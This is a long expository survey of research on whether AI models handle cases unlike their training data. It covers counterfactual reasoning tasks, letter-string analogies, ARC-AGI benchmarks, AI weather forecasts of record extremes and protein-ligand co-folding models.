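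Some evidence on the claim about algorithms comes from puzzles used by Padmakumar and colleagues, which ask for feasible but unusual uses of common objects. A small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, earned an average quality score of 0.62, compared with 0.91 for the reference solutions. Another language model did the grading, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's scores. The result shows that even a small model can often propose workable uses, and current models are far more capable. However, the uses may not have been new to the model, because its training data may have included similar ones. The puzzles also supply the goal, whereas Roli and colleagues regard choosing one's own goals as an essential part of the ability.

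Their argument is hardest to assess when a language model succeeds, because a defender can say that any clever use it proposes was implicit in the human writing it was trained on. That may be correct in a given case, but people also get most of their ideas about objects from others. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to describe a use, or kind of use, that people can find and no algorithm could, and agree beforehand on what would count as finding it. Without that, the more defensible conclusion is that a tester's list of variables may leave out one that turns out to matter, as Le Verrier's list of possible masses left out a change to the law of gravity.

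### Stating the domain first

A tester can accept this limit and call a state unseen only relative to a stated description. Before the test, the tester specifies which variables make up a state, which differences in wording to ignore, which training data to search and what information the model may receive. For dropped objects, the variables might be material, size, height and landing surface, each with a few values, and the training data could be the public corpus of an open model. The tester then looks for combinations that no passage describes, perhaps a large glass ball dropped a few centimetres onto wet sand, and asks the model about each in several wordings.

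A good result would support the specific claim that the model predicts what happens for combinations of material, size, height and floor that its training corpus does not describe. Others could check the claim, repeat the test with another model, or argue that the search missed a passage. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls for explicit definitions for much the same reason. It found that the better method for detecting unfamiliar text depends on how the text is unfamiliar.

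The first drawback is that the test result now depends on how states are described. If colour is one of the variables, a pink glass ball may be an unseen state even though a green one is familiar, and the model gets credit for an easy question. If the variables leave out the floor, a drop onto carpet and a drop onto stone count as the same state, and no single answer is right for both. Goodman's "grue" shows that logic alone does not pick out the right variables. A tester who wants the model to look good can also choose a description that makes easy questions count as new, which is a reason to fix the description before seeing the answers and to let critics propose others.

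The second limitation is narrow scope. Passing such a test supports a claim about dropped objects under four variables. It is only weak evidence about objects in accelerating lifts, and weaker evidence about why people drop things. This may be enough for an engineer who needs a model to do one well-defined job. Someone who asks whether a language model understands the world would need results from many domains, and it is unclear how to choose or weight those domains.

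## Experiments that give language models new rules

It is easy to write a sentence that no language model has read, but hard to say how new it is, so some researchers keep a familiar task and change one of its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function that turns an input x into an answer under a set of conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers, and w includes the convention of counting in tens. Most tests change x, but Wu and colleagues change w and call the results counterfactual tasks.

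Suppose the model has to add 27 and 35 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the number after 8 is written 10. Seven plus five is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63. A system that knows only everyday addition would return 62. A good transfer test needs problems like this one, where the two rules give different answers. The sum 12 + 13 would not work, because it is 25 in both bases.

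Base 9 does appear on the internet, but the test by Wu and colleagues only requires it to be much rarer in text than base 10. A model with a general method for adding should do about equally well in any base, while one that relies on patterns specific to base 10 should do worse in other bases.

### Arithmetic, chess and other tasks with a changed rule

A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction about the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with easier questions, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. The table gives the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on two-digit sums.

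| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Sums, plain prompt | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Sums, asked to think step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Sums, step by step after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly but couldn't add in it reliably. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than how far the base was from 10.

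The last row complicates that explanation. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so sixteen examples cannot supply the answers. A model that gets 88% of the sums right after seeing them must be applying some procedure that works in base 9, even if it needed the examples to do so. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained, but the drop from about 60 points to 12 seems at least as informative.

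"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested language models on eleven tasks, under both the usual rules and changed ones. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time when judging whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, it was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although it could always name the new starting squares. Its accuracy fell less on logic problems, from 99% to 83% when the premises contradicted common sense. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2 also tended to do worse under changed rules.

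The changed task is sometimes harder in itself. A musician who must name the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues accept this. They hypothesize that people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time, but they did not test people. They also found that models that did well under the usual rule tended to do well under the changed one. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

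### Alphabets in the wrong order

Unlike the arithmetic study, the research in the dispute over letter puzzles includes human scores. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and must change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average university student on most of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

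Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, replied that GPT-3 might have succeeded because its training data contained similar puzzles. They reordered the alphabet and asked for the same kinds of change. Mitchell and a colleague, Martha Lewis, built on this idea in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). Mitchell's remark about letter puzzles at the February 2024 meeting was based on this work. Suppose e and m trade places in the alphabet, so that e now follows l. Replacing the last letter of i j k l with the next letter should then give i j k e, and a model that answers i j k m has used the ordinary alphabet.

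Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the tests by reordering between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with a sequence of symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. When a puzzle also required a further step, such as applying the change to a longer string or to doubled letters, people were right only 36% of the time and GPT-4 27%. People still scored higher than every model, but by a smaller margin.

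They also tested number grids in which the solver fills a blank. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, the missing number is 5. One variant moved the blank elsewhere in the grid, and another replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing every digit in the grid with a symbol barely affected the models' performance. Moving the blank had a large effect, although GPT-4 could locate it in all nine positions the researchers checked. The position probably mattered because a model can solve a puzzle with the blank at the end by continuing the text, which language models learn to do in training. If so, the models depended more on the puzzle's layout than on familiar digits.

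Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for the failures with strange alphabets. A model has to find each letter's position in a list to solve these puzzles, and language models of the time were bad at counting. They tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It used programs to look up positions, without prompting, and did about as well as the human participants. Its errors followed a sensible alternative rule 46% of the time, compared with 39% for human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

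This shows that a system built around GPT-4 could solve puzzles that GPT-4 alone often failed, but it is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the model without programs to give only the answer, while the model with programs could reason at length. The improvement may have come from the reasoning, the programs or both. GPT-4 without programs also did worse than people overall, even though some of the puzzles involve only the next letter in the list. A model can find that letter without counting, and Lewis and Mitchell found that models could usually name it in an altered alphabet when asked directly.

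Neither side tested the reasoning models that companies began to release in late 2024. Developers train these models to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Most of the evidence on how they handle new rules comes from other tests.

### Prompts that break one rule of a language

There is a correct answer when the tester announces a new rule, but it is less clear what a model should do when a prompt simply breaks the rules it has learned. Reizinger and colleagues used such prompts in their argument about models with identical scores, and found that transformers often continued them sensibly. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) examined whether only transformers do this, using small networks trained from scratch.

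Mészáros and colleagues trained each network on a language defined by two rules, such as Reizinger's language, in which all the a's come before the b's and there are equally many of each. They then gave the network prompts that break one of the rules. If the network still follows the other rule, they call this rule extrapolation. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the results.

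| Surviving rule | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| As many a's as b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired and properly nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |

The transformer does best on three of these rules and worst on the other. It satisfied the rule about even numbers in only 39% of ordinary cases, so it had not learned that rule, and its failure to follow it in unseen cases is not really a failure to extrapolate. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracies they recorded for each network, so the figures somewhat overstate typical performance.

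They admit that it is unclear why a network ought to keep the surviving rule, since the training data do not show how to finish such prompts. To say what a rational predictor would do, they adapt an idea from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The predictor considers every possible program that could have produced the training data and lets all of them vote on the next symbol:

p(next | prompt, data) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(next | prompt), with wᵢ proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(data).

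Here pᵢ is the forecast of program i, pᵢ(data) is the probability it assigns to the training data, and Kᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest way to write program i. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight. Because the prompt does not affect the weights, the predictor makes a forecast even for prompts that could never occur in training.

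No computer can carry out this calculation, because it runs over all possible programs. The lengths also depend on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" depended on which words Goodman's speakers started with. Still, the scheme gives one precise sense in which keeping the surviving rule can be reasonable, if the shortest explanations of the data treat the two rules separately. Mészáros and colleagues found a hint that transformers favour short explanations. During training, their network first learned to put the a's before the b's, and only later learned the more complicated rule of matching their numbers.

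### Languages drawn at random

Rules that testers invent by hand tend to resemble something familiar. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) instead chose rules at random. They sampled deterministic finite automata, the kind of machine that Vafa and colleagues used for street maps, but with only three states and three symbols. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025, and they later added GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, to the models they tested.

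In the labelling task, the model sees a string in which each symbol is followed by a 1 if the string so far belongs to the language and a 0 if it doesn't. If the language consists of strings with an even number of a's, abcab becomes a0b0c0a1b1. After 29 labels, the model must give the thirtieth. In the completion task, it sees thirty strings of ten symbols that belong to the language and must finish another.

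The main comparison is with n-gram predictors, which only look for repetition. A 6-gram predictor takes the last five characters, finds where they occurred before, and returns the character that most often followed them. If they haven't occurred before, it tries the last four. Gupta and colleagues also wrote a program that checks every three-state machine against the examples.

| Predictor | Completion | Labelling |
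|---|---|---|
| Check of all three-state machines | 100% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Best open model on each task | 79.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, with the kind of rule explained | 87.5% | 96.6% |

The open models were 18 versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and similar systems. The researchers also tested o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-3.5. All of them did worse than the 6-gram predictor on both tasks when the prompts did not explain the problem.

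The last row qualifies that result. In this version, the researchers described the machine as a house with three rooms, painted red or green, with portals leading from room to room. GPT-5 then labelled strings about as well as the program that checks every machine, whose score is limited only because the examples sometimes leave the answer open. It could apparently find the rule once it knew what kind of rule to look for. People who needed a hint to apply the story of the general to the tumour had a similar difficulty. On completion, GPT-5 improved but stayed behind the 6-gram predictor. (The researchers tested it on only 30 machines because of the cost, so differences of a few points mean little.)

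The 6-gram predictor labelled 93.5% of the strings correctly by copying, even though these languages were new to it and it has no record of the machine's state. A language model with the same score might be copying too. The extrapolation test is therefore better at exposing a weakness than at showing that a system has found the rule, unless the tester picks strings that copying would label incorrectly.

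### Towers of Hanoi and crowded boats

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, started a much more public argument. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose rules stay fixed while the size grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

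The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with versions of the last two that do not reason at length. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning even though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The study's title encouraged many readers to conclude that the models only appear to reason.

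Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with two main objections. The first was that the models had to print every move, and a solution for 15 discs has 32,767 of them. If each move takes about ten tokens, that is more than 300,000 tokens, far above the models' limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. The second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross with a boat that holds three, so a model that failed to get them across was not making a mistake.

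The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those items should not have counted. The objection about length explains less, because the models were already failing at ten discs, which need roughly 10,000 tokens at the same rate, well within the limit. But a model that fails to list every move correctly may still understand the puzzle. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, will complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. Psychologists would call this a gap between competence and performance. Asking for a program that prints the moves avoids this problem, but a correct program is not strong evidence of understanding either, since programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise for decades.

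In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests with changes that addressed the objections. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the length of a single answer no longer mattered, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs. These results partly support the original study's conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi but contradict its conclusion about river crossings. Both puzzles, like Sarrof and colleagues' longer plans, test whether a model can keep applying a familiar rule, not whether it can apply a new one.

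### Chains of thought in a small network

In August 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University asked whether chains of reasoning carry over to cases unlike those in training. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, describes small transformers trained to apply operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another rotates the string by one position. When a task applied two operations in a row, the networks learned to write out the string produced by the first.

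The models applied combinations of rules they had practised almost perfectly, but did very badly on new combinations. They also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training, and sometimes wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. A little training on the new kind of case fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chain of reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

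Critics, including the software engineer Sean Goedecke, objected that the networks were far too small to support a conclusion about chatbots. The basic design had four layers and had not been trained on English. The tasks also involved no decisions, whereas a reasoning model can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. This objection seems right about the title's claim regarding large language models. The experiment does establish that writing out steps does not by itself make a network extrapolate. It doesn't show how much variety in training would be enough, and Kang's team had found that more varied videos helped a good deal with new combinations.

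### Puzzles built so that every rule is new

The ARC tests are the most sustained attempt to measure whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before. François Chollet published the first in 2019. He argued that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data, and that a better measure is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

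Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. Every puzzle has its own rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must apply this rule to another grid. Chollet tried to limit the required knowledge to things people learn very early, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like. He kept some puzzles private so that nobody could train on them.

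Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the series, had confirmed a score of 98% on this test for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but a puzzle may combine several rules, make one rule depend on the context, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer. At least two people had solved each puzzle in at most two attempts. Reasoning models at the time scored only a few per cent. In February 2026, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

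ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games and gives no instructions. The system has to press buttons to find out what they do, infer what counts as winning and then win. The score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system with a low score may still have made progress. The foundation says people can solve all of the games.

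At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.50%. The foundation published this figure in an April revision; the March version had listed a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best, with 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both results are for the same model on the same day, but they used different harnesses, the software that sends the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The foundation uses its standard harness for every company, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The other harness lets a company use its own features for managing the model's context over a long game, and in this case OpenAI designed them. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation does not claim the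 result amounts to artificial general intelligence.

### New skill or practice with the format

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months has at least two possible explanations. The models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or developers may have trained them on many games of the same type. The history of ARC-AGI-1 gives some reason to suspect the second. OpenAI had trained the version of o3 that did so well in 2024 on most of the public practice puzzles. This was allowed because the puzzles are meant for practice, but it means o3 had already been trained on the format.

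In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all the grids of ARC-AGI-1, but its preview version scored 0.37% on the games. The two scores use different scales, and the games also require exploration and a long memory. Still, if the model had solved the grids through a general ability to find new rules, it would probably have done better on the games. In a smaller example of the same problem, moving a blank in Lewis and Mitchell's number grids cut GPT-4's score by 33 points.

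There are also good reasons to think the gains involve more than familiarity. The foundation scores models on unpublished games, each with its own rules, so remembering the solution to one game would not solve another. Ordinary contamination, where test items appear in the training data, is therefore a poor explanation for a score of 62.7%. Practice on similar games could teach a model to try each button, track what changes and drop a guess that fails. These habits help in any unfamiliar game, and people learn them through practice too.

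Training aimed at the format and a real gain in ability can therefore occur together, and probably both did. The proportions are hard to estimate because companies do not publish their training data. A tester could learn more by giving the models a new test with similar demands in a form no developer has seen, such as a game described in words or played through sound. If a later model improves as much on the new test as it did on ARC-AGI-3, the skill is general, but if it improves only on ARC-AGI-3, developers have mostly taught it that type of game. Spiesberger and colleagues found the second pattern when they trained models on reworded benchmark questions.

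Astra had the same knowledge of games with both harnesses, so the extra 37 points came from how OpenAI's features handled its record of earlier moves. Perhaps the standard harness made the model lose information it needed, much as having to use a stick made the trap tube harder for chimpanzees. In that case, 99.9% is the better guide to what the model can work out. But the features may also solve part of the problem for the model by selecting which information to keep. Running a weaker model with the same features would help separate these possibilities, because it should also improve greatly if the gain comes mostly from that selection.

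Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would support only the claim that a model can work out new rules built from familiar ideas. Its games draw on a small stock of ideas about objects, numbers and space, so that people can solve them without special knowledge. A model that learned those ideas in training has far fewer rules to search than the screen allows. This is a legitimate way to solve the games, and people do something similar, as Marcus's human subjects did when they took copying to be the obvious rule. But success on them gives little indication of how the model would do when the right ideas are missing from that stock, as in Le Verrier's search for Vulcan or an unsolved problem in mathematics.

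## Deployed predictors facing events outside their records

The new cases a weather forecaster faces don't have to be invented, unlike the rules of a new puzzle. Heatwaves break records, chemists make molecules that no database contains, and mathematicians keep lists of unanswered questions. A tester who waits for such cases can't pick the ones that suit a favourite explanation. People also rely on many of these predictors, so the errors have consequences. But the tester has less control, and a real event differs from earlier ones in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell why a prediction failed.

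### Hurricanes removed from the record

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A typical AI model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. One such model, FourCastNet, describes the state with 20 quantities at each of about a million points. No two days match exactly at that level of detail, so every forecast strictly involves an unseen state. Storms stronger than any in the training data are harder cases.

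Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such cases by deleting strong cyclones from the training data. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and excluded roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. For comparison, they made a second version by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each version, then tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

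One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023. Nearly all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hectopascals. The smaller amount of data did not cause this, because networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken.

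Ordinary scores did not reveal the failure, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Nothing in their forecasts indicated a problem either. Sun and colleagues point out that forecasting a moderate storm when a strong one is coming is the worst kind of error for people who must decide whether to evacuate.

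The networks failed to extrapolate to a combination missing from their training data, low pressure together with the structure of a tropical cyclone. Pressures below 988 hectopascals did occur in the training data, but in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour.

A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers deleted strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, then tested the networks on storms in that ocean. The networks predicted that all the test storms would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on the full dataset. Because the inputs implicitly contain the location, a network could instead have learned that Pacific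 storms never get very strong.

Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for a success in Dubai, where the rain in April 2024 was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that an AI model forecast the event up to eight days ahead, probably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

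### Wind and pressure that do not fit together

The cyclone study also examined whether the successful networks had learned a basic law of cyclones. Above the layer of air near the ground, the winds circling a storm approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure, and the right side is the push needed to keep the air moving in a circle at that speed.

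The V² term makes the law a good test of extrapolation. At 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north, a wind of 30 metres per second requires Z to rise by about 2.0 metres per kilometre outwards, and a wind of 60 metres per second requires about 7.6. Doubling the wind therefore requires nearly four times the slope, so a straight line fitted to weak storms would be badly wrong for strong ones.

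Storms in ERA5 obey the law of balance between wind and pressure, but the forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. Networks trained on all the storms obeyed it no better than those trained without the strong ones. A network can therefore forecast how deep a storm will become without keeping its winds and pressures consistent. Sun and colleagues infer that the failure on strong storms came mainly from the lack of training examples, not from the lack of balance.

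FourCastNet is an early model, which the researchers chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but they did not test any. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a more favourable result for a different task. The developers of a network that generates rainstorms withheld 96 of the most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data, and some of the storms it generated still went beyond the boundary of that data. However, they had instructed it to generate extreme storms. Generating a storm of the right size is also easier than predicting that a particular weak storm will grow into one.

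AI forecasts can also fail on storms that take unusual paths, even if the training data includes storms just as strong. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall. But according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), it did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

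### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The records are not independent, because one heatwave can break them at thousands of neighbouring points.

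*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) compares three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. Across all the data, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast ranges. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every range. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in training. The study's final version adds that HRES also slightly underestimated heat and wind records, though far less than the AI models did.

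Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the physical equations in HRES, which still apply when weather exceeds historical records. They expected newer AI models that forecast probabilities to have the same weakness, since those models train on the same historical data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* and found the opposite. They first argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because its AI models had been trained to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that standard is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of being 42 °C and a 90% chance of being 36 °C. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and minimises squared error will predict the average,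 36.6 °C, which is below the record. If a tester checks only the days when the record was broken, this forecaster is always 5.4 °C too low, while one who predicts 42 °C every day looks perfect.

HRES gives one physically possible outcome instead of an average, so it can hit or overshoot a record that an average would miss. This explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, where there is less uncertainty to average over. However, the researchers scored HRES against its own starting analyses, which may help it at those lead times.

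Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. They used two Google DeepMind models and ECMWF's physics ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction, to predict heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that a record would be broken and the outcome, which is 1 if it was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

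| Forecasts | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

When temperatures broke a record, the average of the AI ensembles was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, depending on the range, and the average of the physics ensemble by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees. The corrected physics ensemble did about as well as the AI models on this measure.

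These results depend on which dataset is used to verify the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, on which their developers had tuned them, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better than those of the physics ensemble. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI forecasts generally fail beyond historical extremes.

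It is much less clear that the AI models understand heatwaves better. The statistical correction contains no theory of weather and adjusts the physics ensemble with six numbers at each place and forecast range, yet it cut the share of completely missed records from about 40% to 9–16%. The raw ensemble did poorly in large part because its forecasts were too close together and often too cool, which a user can fix without learning anything about heat. Like EQUATION in air, the physics ensemble contains the right laws but can still predict worse than a model adapted to local measurements.

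The records may also have been less novel than they sound. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model learns from both. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the whole globe before calling an event out of distribution. The records in the 2022 test are also relative only to data up to 2017, so some were no longer new to the models if their later tuning included hotter days from the years in between. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any limits on extrapolation did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

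Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, forecast cyclone positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds. Its training data included strong cyclones, so this result does not contradict the finding from the experiment that removed them from training.

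### Molecules in altered pockets

Drug designers use a different kind of model to predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein. Recent ones such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, which is called co-folding. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within two ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test, and in 93.2% when given the pocket where the ligand binds. The paper also notes concerns that the test overlaps with the training data.

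In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested the models on proteins whose chemistry they had altered while leaving most of each protein unchanged. One was an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of the attractions that hold ATP in place. In a harsher version, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. The models still tended to put ATP in its usual place, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

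A model that identifies the enzyme and reproduces a memorised position for ATP would make exactly this mistake. The test resembles the tubes that require opposite responses from a rook, because the familiar cue remains while the right answer changes. But the models had to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would no longer bind. The researchers also inferred the expected behaviour from chemical principles and did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory. Overlapping atoms are the clearest evidence against the models, because they would be wrong wherever the ligand actually went.

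New proteins and ligands provide a test that doesn't alter the chemistry. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy strongly tracked similarity to the training data on every measure of success used. The models sometimes failed to generate the right position, and sometimes generated it but ranked another one higher. The second kind of error is less damaging to the claim that a model has learned some chemistry, because a better ranking method might recover the right position.

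A model can also be useful even when it places ligands inaccurately. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that structures from the older AlphaFold 2 gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental structures when researchers checked them against known cases. But when chemists used both to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers of similar quality with each. Predicting which molecules are worth testing may require less than predicting exactly where each one binds.

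### Events after the training cutoff

Events that happen after a language model's training ends cannot be in its training data, but many of them differ from earlier events only in date, like the planetary positions that Ptolemy's scheme predicted.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date, come from regularly updated data. In October 2025, the institute reported adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models compare with people.

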